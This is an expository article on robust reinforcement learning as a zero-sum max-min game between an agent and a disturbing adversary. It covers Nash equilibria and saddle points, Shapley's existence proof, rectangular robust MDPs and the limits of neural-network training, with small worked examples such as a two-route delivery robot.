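# Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Max-Min Game: Why Designs Aim for a Nash Equilibrium, and What Computing One Costs

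## The max-min objective, its two levels and the Nash equilibrium

Robust reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that trains a decision-making program to do well even when conditions are worse than those it met in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves such a program, called the agent, by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with numerical rewards for good results. But a robot that learned to walk on a dry floor may later meet a wet one, its motors may deliver less force than the simulator assumed, or its camera may fog over. Robust methods therefore define a set of disturbances in advance and look for the agent that does best under the worst of them. Most designs turn this into an explicit game by adding a second player, the adversary, which searches for the worst disturbance. They take an equilibrium of the game as the solution.

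### Policies, returns and Markov decision processes

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start. J(π) is the expected return of π.

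In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives an example of a three-cell corridor that can be solved by hand. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value V of walking right satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. From the left cell, the value is about 0.857 by the same reasoning.

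Now suppose the floor may be worse, so that a step succeeds with some probability between 0.5 and 0.8. A failed step only delays the reward, so the worst case is a success probability of 0.5, which lowers the value from the left cell to about 0.744. The policy's natural return, meaning its return without an adversary, is 0.857, and its robust return, meaning its return under attack, is 0.744. Both terms follow Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*.

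In the corridor, the worst case lowers the score but does not change the best policy, which is still to walk right. In other problems, the worst case can change the best policy too. In Garrido-Merchán's second example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to an outcome worth either 10 or 0. Action a reaches the good outcome with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and action b reaches it with a probability of exactly 0.7. At the midpoint of 0.75, action a is worth 7.5 and action b is worth 7.0. In the worst case, action a is worth 6.0 and action b is still worth 7.0. An agent that maximises the average therefore picks a, while a robust agent picks b, and more data about the average outcome of a would not make them agree. A model like this, in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a stated uncertainty set, is a robust MDP.

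### Four places where an adversary can act

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, groups disturbances by whether they affect the agent's observations, actions or environment. It helps to split environment disturbances into forces applied to the system during a run and changes to the simulator's parameters, which gives four categories.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let the adversary apply forces to the robot. They reasoned that an error in a simulator affects a robot much as an extra push would. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. In their simulated two-legged walker, the adversary pushes on each foot in two dimensions, so it chooses four numbers per time step. In their inverted pendulum, it pushes on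 the centre of the pendulum. A cap on the force sets how hard the problem is. With a cap of zero, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a high enough cap, no policy can do the task.

The adversary can also alter the agent's actions before they are executed. In Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), the system executes (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. With α = 0.1, if the agent picks 1 and the adversary picks −1, the system executes 0.8. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists the real problems that such an adversary represents, including actuator noise, a limited power range and actuator failure.

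An attack on observations changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the environment. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) uses a common constraint, under which the adversary can move each coordinate of the observation at most a small ε from its true value. The paper illustrates the problem with two bridges over a deep valley, a short narrow one and a longer wide one. The short bridge is the better choice when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one may be better in fog. A policy that only reacts more smoothly to noisy input would still take the narrow bridge, so the agent has to account for poor visibility when it plans its route.

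Finally, the adversary may set the simulator's parameters, such as the friction coefficient or the mass of a limb. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) describes an earlier method, Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning, that trains these parameters jointly with the agent. This version is closest to the robust MDP, because choosing a friction coefficient amounts to choosing transition probabilities from a set.

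The four overlap. For instance, designers sometimes use disturbed actions as a stand-in for unknown errors in the dynamics. Observations are more clearly distinct from the other three. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a change to the dynamics at a single step alters the whole future of the run, whereas a false observation does so only if it changes what the agent decides. They also warn that if the set is so large that the adversary may do nearly anything, training ends in a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability, because no better policy holds up in every environment in the set.

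### From two levels to one

Write J(π, ν) for the agent's expected return when the agent follows π and the adversary follows ν. The design problem is a bi-level program, meaning an optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem among its constraints:

maximise J(π, ν⋆(π)) over π,
subject to: ν⋆(π) minimises J(π, ν) over ν.

The lower line is the inner problem, which is to find the worst adversary for a fixed agent. The upper line is the outer problem, which is to improve the agent against that adversary. The inner problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains this for disturbed actions. If the fixed agent is treated as part of the environment, the adversary faces its own MDP, in which its reward is whatever the agent loses.

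Bi-level programs are awkward in general, because the lower player pursues aims of its own and the upper player has to predict where they lead. Here the adversary maximises −J, which is the same thing as minimising J. Several adversaries may tie for worst, but a tie makes no difference, since all of them leave the agent with the same return. Whichever one the inner problem delivers, the number that reaches the upper level is the minimum of J(π, ν) over ν. The constraint can therefore move into the objective, and the two levels collapse into

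max_π min_ν J(π, ν).

This is the max-min objective. The setting is a zero-sum Markov game if both players observe the state, act simultaneously, jointly determine the next state and receive rewards r and −r. Pinto and colleagues use this setup.

The two-level problem collapses into the max-min problem only if the adversary's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, and not every design meets this condition. Schott and colleagues leave the adversary's objective open in their general formulation, so it may be a hostile reward or some measure of how much the agent's behaviour changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, give the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where R(s) grows as the robot gets closer to falling over. They want the adversary to ease off in states where further disturbance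 teaches the agent nothing. This may well make training steadier, but the adversary now minimises something other than the agent's return, so the two-level problem is no longer the max-min problem for J.

### Two routes, two disturbances

A delivery robot must take one of two routes. Route A is sheltered from the wind but crosses ground that may freeze, and route B is open to the wind but stays passable in frost. The disturbance set consists of wind and ice, and the returns are as follows.

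| | Wind | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 | 0 |
| Route B | 1 | 3 |

Suppose first that each player must make a definite (pure) choice. If the robot commits first to route A, the adversary answers with ice and the return is 0. If it commits to B, the adversary answers with wind and the return is 1. Max-min is therefore 1, which the robot guarantees by choosing B. If the adversary commits first, the robot answers wind with A and earns 4, or answers ice with B and earns 3. The adversary therefore chooses ice, and min-max is 3.

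Min-max is always at least as large as max-min. For any pair (π, ν), the worst return of π is at most J(π, ν), which is at most the best return any policy can get against ν. Because this holds for every pair, the largest worst-case return (max-min) cannot exceed the smallest best-reply return (min-max). The difference between min-max and max-min is the duality gap, which here is 3 − 1 = 2.

The relevant value is 1 for a robot whose designers must fix its policy without knowing what the weather will be. The value of 3 applies to a robot that learns which disturbance is coming before it chooses its route. That forecast would be worth 2, the difference between the two values.

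A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of pure choices in the table is a Nash equilibrium. If the robot chooses A and the adversary chooses ice, the robot would switch to B. The adversary would then switch to wind, the robot would return to A, and the adversary would return to ice.

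Now suppose both players can randomise. If the robot takes route A with probability p, its expected return is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p against wind and 0p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p against ice. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/3, and the return there is 2. If the adversary sends wind with probability q, the robot expects 4q on route A and 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q on route B. The larger of these is smallest where they are equal, at q = 1/2, and the return is again 2. Max-min and min-max now both equal 2, which is called the value of the game, so the duality gap is zero and the order of play no longer matters.

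The pair (p = 1/3, q = 1/2) is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game this is the same thing as a saddle point, a pair (π⋆, ν⋆) that satisfies

J(π, ν⋆) ≤ J(π⋆, ν⋆) ≤ J(π⋆, ν) for every π and every ν.

The left half means that the agent cannot do better by changing its policy, and the right half means that the adversary cannot lower the return by changing its own. The duality gap is zero at a saddle point because min-max is at most J(π⋆, ν⋆) by the left half, max-min is at least J(π⋆, ν⋆) by the right half, and max-min can never exceed min-max. Conversely, if the two values are equal and some pair of policies attains them, that pair is a saddle point, which is why *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the equality and the existence of a Nash equilibrium as equivalent. For finite tables like this one, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees the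 equality if both sides may randomise.

A return of 2 is twice what the best definite route guarantees, but it is an average over many trips. On any one trip the robot may take A in ice and earn nothing. The guarantee also holds only if the disturbance does not depend on how the robot's coin landed. If an opponent can watch the robot set off before picking wind or ice, the best guarantee is 1 again.

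So randomising matters in these games, although a single agent in an MDP never needs to randomise. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor prove that with blended actions the optimal robust policy is in general stochastic. The literature uses two kinds of randomisation. A stochastic policy draws an action at random at each step. The mixed equilibrium in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) is a probability distribution over whole policies, which training approximates by sampling.

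In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the agent commits first and the adversary responds to what it sees. When the adversary's objective is exactly −J, the agent's return is the max-min value by construction, and it equals the Nash value whenever the duality gap is zero. In the two-route game with pure choices, route B answered by wind is a Stackelberg equilibrium with return 1, although no Nash equilibrium exists. Stackelberg equilibria are easier to obtain than Nash equilibria in other settings too. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), which concerns a related game between a learner and an adversary outside reinforcement learning, requires an additional convexity assumption to get from a Stackelberg equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium. Which of the two a designer should want is disputed, and the answer depends on what the adversary can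 see in deployment.

Exploitability measures how far a given policy is from the guarantee it could have had. It is the value of the game minus the policy's return against its own worst adversary. With a value of 2, four policies for the delivery robot compare like this:

| Probability of route A | Return in wind | Return in ice | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
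| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Always taking route A, the policy in the first row, earns 2 against the equilibrium adversary ν⋆, which sends wind half the time. The equilibrium policy earns the same, so always taking route A is a best response to ν⋆, yet it has the highest exploitability in the table. Training an agent against one fixed adversary, even the equilibrium one, is therefore not enough to make it robust. Pinto and colleagues similarly argue for training the adversary along with the agent because an agent can overfit to a fixed adversary.

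The same table shows what can go wrong when the adversary's objective departs from −J. Suppose the designers add a term like the one Wu and colleagues use, and it equals 5 for route A in ice. The adversary now compares 4 for wind with 0 + 5 for ice, and sends wind. The outer problem then assigns route A a return of 4 and selects it, though its worst case is still 0. The value of 5 is invented and deliberately crude, but any adversary that doesn't choose the worst case can make a fragile policy look better than it is in this way.

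### Three ways to train the pair

Designers can't write down the table when they use neural networks, so they train both players by gradient steps on estimates of J. They do this in three basic patterns. We can compare the patterns using the delivery robot, because its expected return has a simple form, J = 2 + 6(p − 1/3)(q − 1/2). The agent's gradient is 6(q − 1/2) and the adversary's is 6(p − 1/3), so each depends only on the other player's strategy.

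In simultaneous training, the agent steps up its gradient while the adversary steps down its own, each responding to the other's previous strategy. This is the simplest form of gradient descent-ascent. At p = q = 1/2, the agent's gradient is zero, so p stays at 0.5, while a step size of 0.1 moves q down to 0.4.

Alternating training updates one player while holding the other fixed, then swaps them. Pinto and colleagues run a set number of updates on the agent against the current adversary, then a set number on the adversary against the new agent, and repeat. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the same pattern for attacks on observations. If the adversary of the delivery robot moves first, q falls to 0.4 as before, but the agent now responds to the change by lowering p to 0.44. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes an inner loop for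 the adversary and an outer loop for the driving policy. The method is still alternating training, because the inner loop only tracks the optimal attack and need not reach it before the policy changes.

A nested loop solves the inner problem of the bi-level program fully before each outer step. At p = 1/2 the adversary's best response is ice every time, so q = 0 and the agent's gradient is −3, which pushes it towards route B much more strongly than either of the other patterns does. In effect the agent climbs the worst-case curve, the smaller of 1 + 3p and 3 − 3p, which peaks at p = 1/3. It settles there if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

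With a zero-sum objective and a smooth inner minimum, the outer step of a nested loop needs only the agent's own gradient, taken against the solved adversary. In a general bi-level program, as Garrido-Merchán sets out, the upper player's gradient has a second term, for how the lower player's answer changes with the upper player's parameters. That term vanishes here because, at the minimum, a small change in the adversary has no first-order effect on J. Most of the computation goes into solving for the adversary, since each outer step contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. Deep reinforcement learning systems rarely solve that problem fully. They stop the inner loop early, so the agent maximizes only an estimate of its worst-case return. The estimate errs on the high side, because an adversary that has not finished training leaves the agent with at least as much return as the worst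 one would.

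## Why designers aim for an equilibrium: the existence proofs

Designers aim for an equilibrium because the agent's equilibrium policy comes with a guarantee. If v is the return J(π⋆, ν⋆) at a saddle point, the right half of the saddle inequality gives J(π⋆, ν) ≥ v for every allowed ν, so the agent earns at least v against every adversary in the set, including those that never appeared in training. The left half gives J(π, ν⋆) ≤ v for every π. A policy's worst-case return is at most its return against ν⋆, so no policy guarantees more than v. The agent's equilibrium policy therefore solves the max-min problem. A designer who suspects that a better policy exists can fix ν⋆ and look for one that earns more than v against it.

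It also doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. A zero-sum game may have several, but v equals the game's max-min value at each.

### Testing a policy, and finding the worst case by learning

Exploitability makes the guarantee measurable. Its definition uses v, which designers rarely know, but they can bound v using a pair of trained policies. If we fix the agent and find its worst adversary, the return is a lower bound on v, because no policy guarantees more than v. If we fix the adversary and find the best agent against it, the return is an upper bound, because that agent does at least as well as π⋆, which earns at least v against any adversary.

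Suppose the delivery robot takes route A half the time and its adversary sends wind with probability 0.6. The robot's worst return is 1.5, in ice. Against this adversary, route A earns 2.4 and route B earns 1.8, so the best reply earns 2.4. The value must lie between 1.5 and 2.4, and the robot's exploitability is at most 0.9. (It is in fact 0.5.)

In deep reinforcement learning, both replies are found by training, which may not find the best ones. If the attacker's reply is too weak, the lower bound is too high, as in an unfinished nested loop, and if the agent's reply is too weak, the upper bound is too low. Both errors shrink the measured gap, so a small gap is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker was strong.

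The game is also convenient to set up. Ten simulator parameters with ten settings each give ten billion simulators, too many to try even before counting disturbances that change during a run. Because the inner problem is itself a reinforcement learning problem, the designer can hand this search to an adversary that learns with the same algorithm as the agent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor point out that disturbed actions simplify the setup further, because a single number α, the adversary's share of control, implicitly defines the whole uncertainty set. They acknowledge that such an adversary can't represent every kind of worst case.

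All of this assumes that a saddle point exists. Von Neumann's theorem proves that one exists when the game can be written as a finite table of payoffs, but this doesn't cover a robot that acts many times in a row.

### Shapley's proof for Markov games

In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) introduced what are now usually called Markov games and proved that the zero-sum ones have a value. Markov games were the first general model of games that unfold over time (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*).

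A longer version of the delivery problem shows why von Neumann's theorem isn't enough. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day with γ = 0.9, and ice on route A now breaks the robot and ends the run. If the robot chooses independently each day, taking route A with probability p, its return when every day is icy is (3 − 3p)/(0.1 + 0.9p). That is 30 at p = 0, 0 at p = 1, and only about 2.7 at p = 1/2, far below the average of the first two, 15. The minimax theorem requires the return to be concave in the agent's strategy, meaning that a mixture does at least as well as the average of the strategies it mixes. Here it does much worse, because a robot that takes route A half the time rarely lasts long enough to earn the later rewards.

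Shapley's way round this was to look at one decision at a time. Suppose we already know the value v of being in working order tomorrow morning. Today's choice is then a one-step game with tomorrow's value added in:

| | Wind | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 + 0.9v | 0 |
| Route B | 1 + 0.9v | 3 + 0.9v |

Von Neumann's theorem does apply to this table. In general, let v(s) be a guess at the value of each state s, let a and b be the two players' actions, and let x and y be their probabilities of choosing them. Solving the one-step game at every state gives a new guess, Tv:

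(Tv)(s) = max_x min_y Σ_{a,b} x(a) y(b) [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ].

Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, calls T, in its undiscounted form, the Shapley operator and gives a compact version of the proof.

The first step is to show that T is a γ-contraction, meaning that it reduces the largest gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its size. If guesses v and w differ by at most d at every state, the entries of their tables differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and only the discounted future differs. A table's value changes by no more than the largest change in its entries, so Tv and Tw also differ by at most γd. Applying T repeatedly therefore converges from any starting guess to a single point v⋆ with Tv⋆ = v⋆.

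For the delivery robot, a starting guess of 0 becomes 2, then about 3.57, then about 4.86. The fixed point is v⋆ = 40/3, about 13.33, and after fifty rounds the error must be below 0.07. At the fixed point, 0.9v⋆ is 12, so the table's entries are 16 and 0 for route A and 13 and 15 for route B. The robot's optimal probability of taking route A is 1/9, down from 1/3 when only one trip was at stake. The adversary sends ice one day in six instead of every other day.

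We still have to show that v⋆ is the value of the long game. Suppose the agent plays, at each state, its optimal mixture for the one-step game built from v⋆. Whatever the adversary does, today's expected reward plus γ times the expected v⋆ of tomorrow's state is at least v⋆ of today's state. If we multiply this inequality by γ^t for day t and add up all the days, every v⋆ term cancels except the first, so the expected return is at least v⋆(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the adversary can keep the expected return from exceeding v⋆(s₀). The two strategies therefore form a saddle point. Both depend only on the current state, and their guarantees hold even against an opponent that uses the full history.

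The argument also shows how small mistakes add up. If the agent's mixture falls short by ε in each one-step game, the total shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ) by Sorin's bound. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per decision may lower the return by as much as 1.

Shapley assumed finitely many states and actions, with players who know the state and the payoffs and choose simultaneously. Instead of using a discount factor, he assumed that every step has at least some positive probability s of ending the game, which makes the contraction factor 1 − s (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*). The two are interchangeable for this purpose, because a 90% chance of surviving to collect a reward is worth the same, in expectation, as that reward discounted by 0.9.

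Sorin proves that finite discounted games that aren't zero-sum also have equilibria in memoryless strategies, but he has to use a fixed-point theorem on strategies because the contraction argument for values no longer applies. So an adversary with its own objective, like the one Wu and colleagues train, may still reach an equilibrium with the agent, but the guarantee at the start of this section doesn't apply, because it relied on the adversary's best reply being the agent's worst case.

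### Robust MDPs and rectangular uncertainty

Research on robust MDPs led to similar mathematics from a different starting point. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) asked which policy has the best worst case over the uncertainty set. There is no second player in the ordinary sense, though the literature often calls the imagined opponent "nature".

They planned with dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. This works if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in other states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two versions. In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same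 state may depend on each other.

With an sa-rectangular set U, the recursion is

v(s) = max_a min_{P(· | s, a) ∈ U(s, a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

The inner minimum involves only one pair at a time. Nature can choose the worst probabilities for one pair without limiting its choice for any other, so solving the minimisation for each pair separately also solves the joint minimisation. The right-hand side is a γ-contraction by the same argument as before.

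The three-cell corridor shows what happens when the choices are linked. We calculated its worst-case value of 0.744 with both cells wet and a success probability of 0.5 rather than 0.8. If at most one of the two cells can be wet, the true worst case is about 0.798, whichever cell it is. A recursion that takes the worst case cell by cell still treats both as wet and returns 0.744. This is a safe underestimate, but a policy that maximises it may be more cautious than necessary.

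Many of the disturbances that designers care about are linked in this way. A robot's mass and the friction of its floor are often single unknown numbers that apply at every step, so nature can't make the robot heavy in one state and light in the next. Treating these disturbances as rectangular makes the problem tractable but includes combinations that can't occur. Keeping the links represents the disturbances more accurately, but makes the general problem NP-hard.

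The rectangular versions correspond to familiar kinds of games. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) converts an sa-rectangular problem into a game in which nature moves after seeing the agent's action. The construction assumes that the uncertainty set is polyhedral, meaning that it has flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner becomes one of nature's actions. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) converts s-rectangular problems into games, and also converts any finite zero-sum Markov game into an s-rectangular robust MDP. In the s-rectangular case, nature fixes the transitions for all the actions in a state without seeing which one the agent draws.

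This difference explains when the agent should randomise. In the original two-route problem, an sa-rectangular set contains a model with ice on route A and wind on route B. The robot then gets 0 on A and 1 on B, so it should always take B, for a guaranteed return of 1. Randomising doesn't help, because each route has its own worst weather in the same model. If the designer instead chooses an s-rectangular set that requires the same weather on both routes, the same robot can guarantee 2 by randomising.

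### The origin in control theory

The idea of training against a disturbing player comes from control engineering, and in particular from H-infinity control. An engineer there wants a controller for which the total squared error stays below a fixed multiple, β², of the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbance. If r_t is minus the squared error at time t and w_t is the disturbance, this amounts to a game over

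Σ_t ( r_t + β² ‖w_t‖² ),

which the controller maximises and the disturbance minimises. If the system starts at rest and the controller can keep this sum from going below zero, the bound holds for every disturbance. The adversary has no fixed cap on its force. Instead it pays for the force it uses, and because both players share the amended return, the game is still zero-sum.

Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a learning problem. One learner chose the control, another chose the disturbance, and both used a learned estimate of the value. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum, and in the linear case the learned policy matched the analytical solution from H-infinity theory. Later work, such as that of Pinto and colleagues, mostly replaced the penalty on disturbances with a cap. A cap is easier to explain to a user, but its guarantee covers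 only disturbances within the cap, whereas the H-infinity bound weakens in proportion to the disturbance.

### Two models of disturbed actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor connected these proofs to continuous actions such as motor torques. In their probabilistic model, the adversary takes over completely with probability α at each step, like someone who occasionally shoves the robot. Their noisy model blends the two players' actions, as described earlier, and is closer to a constant opposing force.

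Both models are zero-sum Markov games, and the existence proof follows Shapley's with one substitution. Each player now has infinitely many actions, so von Neumann's theorem for finite tables no longer applies at each state, and Tessler, Efroni and Mannor use Sion's more general minimax theorem instead. They assume that the action sets are compact (closed and bounded, for motor torques), that rewards are bounded, and that both rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. With the number of states still finite, Shapley's contraction argument holds, and the game has a value when both players may randomise.

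They also prove that neither player needs to randomise in the probabilistic model. Only one player's action takes effect at each step, so the value of the one-step game is (1 − α) times the best outcome the agent can achieve plus α times the worst outcome the adversary can cause. Each player can therefore choose its action without considering the other's. In the noisy model, the two actions are combined before they reach the system, so the game can't be separated in this way.

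A steering problem shows the difference. An obstacle is straight ahead, the action is a number from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. Let α be 1/2.

In the noisy model, if the robot always steers hard right, the adversary can always steer hard left, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle and gets a reward of 0. Any other deterministic choice fails in the same way. If the robot chooses between hard left and hard right by a coin toss, its expected reward is 1/2 whatever the adversary does, and no policy guarantees more. In the probabilistic model, the robot can always steer hard right. It gets 1 when its action takes effect and 0 when the adversary's action, steering straight, takes effect instead, which again averages 1/2.

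For the probabilistic model, an algorithm also provably converges. In each round, the agent computes a full best response to the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction η of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the distance to the value by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, this bound guarantees that the error halves within about 69 rounds. With η = 0.1 it takes nearly 700, and every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The noisy model has a similar guarantee, but its adversary must solve a small max-min problem at every state, which a single gradient step can't do.

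### Robust policies for a mismatched simulator

*Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren et al., 2022) states the link between robustness and equilibrium most directly. The agent trains on a simulator, and the real environment may differ from it by any perturbation σ in a given set. One player chooses the policy π and the other chooses σ. The paper shows that a Nash equilibrium of this game consists of a robust policy and its worst perturbation. The reasoning is the same as in the guarantee argument, with σ in place of ν.

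An equilibrium gives a robust policy, but a robust policy can exist without an equilibrium, as in the two-route game with pure choices. Li and colleagues mostly consider deterministic policies, but they take a Nash solver as given and so don't address whether an equilibrium exists. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair N times, builds an estimated model from the results, and passes the model and its perturbation set to the solver.

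This separation lets the solver change with the problem. Dynamic programming is enough when perturbations act independently on each pair. When one perturbation applies to all pairs at once, Li and colleagues treat nature as a player that can't tell the pairs apart, and suggest counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information such as poker. This method usually returns a randomised policy, so it is also not limited to deterministic ones.

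They also bound the number of samples. If the perturbation set is fixed and acts independently on each pair, the learned policy's worst case is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ 8H⁴ ln(8SA/δ) / ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a run and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is of roughly the same order as for an ordinary MDP, so by this measure robustness costs little extra data. The figures are large all the same. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound asks for about 3.5 million samples per pair. It is a sufficient number and the real need may be far smaller, but it does not suggest a method for a robot with a camera.

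Their small experiment shows why the source of the training data matters. One important state is unreachable in the simulator but reachable under the perturbation. Two robust methods that learned only from simulated runs never visited that state and so failed under large perturbations, while the method that could query any state found the robust policy. Similarly, an agent that trains against an adversary can miss a worst case if the adversary has no way to lead the agent to it.

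### What the proofs need and neural networks lack

In Shapley's proof, each player chooses its action probabilities separately at every state. A neural network can't do this because all states share the same weights, so an update that improves the policy on ice may make it worse in wind. The network may not even be able to represent the best policy in the proof. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor trained networks that output a single action per state for both of their models. They acknowledge that this is suboptimal for the noisy model. In the steering problem, restricting the policy to a single action per state would reduce the guarantee from 1/2 to 0.

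The minimax theorem also doesn't apply to the networks' weights. It applies to the one-step games because a player can mix two strategies and get the average of their results. Averaging the weights of two networks gives a third network, which may behave like neither of them. The long-run return was not concave even in the delivery problem, which has one probability per player, and there is no reason to expect it to be concave in millions of weights. A saddle point in the space of policies therefore doesn't guarantee that one exists in the space of weights, or that gradient steps would find it.

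The contraction argument assumes that each one-step game has an exact solution at every state. Deep reinforcement learning estimates values from samples and fits them with a network, and the fitting errors can undo the progress of a round. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor say that convergence is no longer guaranteed and that their deep learning method is a heuristic.

The method did fairly well as a heuristic on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In most tasks both models beat ordinary training, even without disturbances. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the task. The tests varied the robot's mass and added random actions, but they didn't include a fresh attacker trained against each finished policy. The results are therefore evidence of useful robustness, but they don't measure how close the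 agents came to an equilibrium.

In the probabilistic model max-min equals min-max, so it should make no difference which player trains more between the other's updates. In one of their experiments, however, performance fell when they gave the adversary more updates than the agent. They suggest that the agent may have had too few updates, or that the stronger adversary may have led training to a poor solution more quickly.

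## When a Nash equilibrium is not the best worst-case policy

A policy has a worst-case return whether or not the game has an equilibrium. The proofs that an equilibrium exists connect it to the worst-case return, but they assume that the players can randomise freely, that the agent sees the true state and that the order of play makes no difference. Deep reinforcement learning often breaks at least one of these assumptions.

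### Networks without a saddle point

The steering problem with an obstacle straight ahead gives an example. Suppose the agent's network has one weight θ between −1 and 1 and always steers by θ, while the adversary's network has one weight ω in the same range and always steers by ω. Each has half the control, so the reward is |θ + ω|/2. The adversary can cancel any θ by setting ω = −θ, so max-min is 0. If the adversary chooses first, the agent can steer fully to one side and earn at least 1/2, so min-max is 1/2. Because the two values differ, no pair of weights is a saddle point, and training has no equilibrium to find.

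A designer can get the equilibrium back by randomising over whole networks. If the agent uses θ = 1 half the time and θ = −1 the other half, it earns 1/2 on average against every ω. This works in general because the expected return is linear in the probabilities that each player assigns to its networks, even if it is irregular in the weights. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that such a mixed equilibrium exists if the return is continuous and the sets of weights are closed and bounded. But the agent draws its network only once per run, so an adversary that remembers the first turn can work out which network the agent is using and block it from then on. A policy that chooses each turn by a separate coin toss avoids this, because earlier turns don't reveal later ones.

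Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues approximate a mixed equilibrium in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*. Langevin sampling adds random noise to each gradient step:

θ ← θ + η ∇J + √(2η) ε ξ,

where η is the step size, ∇J is the gradient of the return in θ, ε sets the strength of the noise and ξ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The adversary does the same with the sign of its gradient reversed. Against a fixed opponent, a long run of such steps visits many settings of the weights and spends more time where the return is better, so it samples from a distribution instead of climbing to a single peak. In their algorithm, each player takes up to 15 noisy steps against a frozen opponent and then moves towards a running average of the weights it visited.

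They use a two-number game, f = θ²ω² − θω, to show why noise might help. The agent chooses θ to maximise f and the adversary chooses ω to minimise it, both between −2 and 2. The only equilibrium is at (0, 0), where the agent gets 0. Both gradients contain the factor 2θω − 1, so they also vanish wherever θω = 1/2. At θ = 1 and ω = 1/2, the agent gets −1/4. It could get 2 by jumping to θ = −2, but its gradient is zero because its return is at a minimum. Gradient descent-ascent with very small steps always ends at a point where θω = 1/2 if it starts with θω above 1/2. Using exact curvature does not get it to the equilibrium either.

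With noise, the players do leave this curve, and two noisy steps from a point on it lower the expected value of θω. The drop is small: with a step size of 0.1, starting from θ = 1 and ω = 1/2, the paper's formula gives a decrease from 0.5 to about 0.489. The proof covers only those two steps, so it doesn't establish that the players reach the equilibrium.

Agents trained on eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo against an adversary with a 10% share of each action, then were tested with masses and friction values not used in training. The method with Langevin noise did better than two methods without it. It also succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler, Efroni and Mannor had reported a failure.

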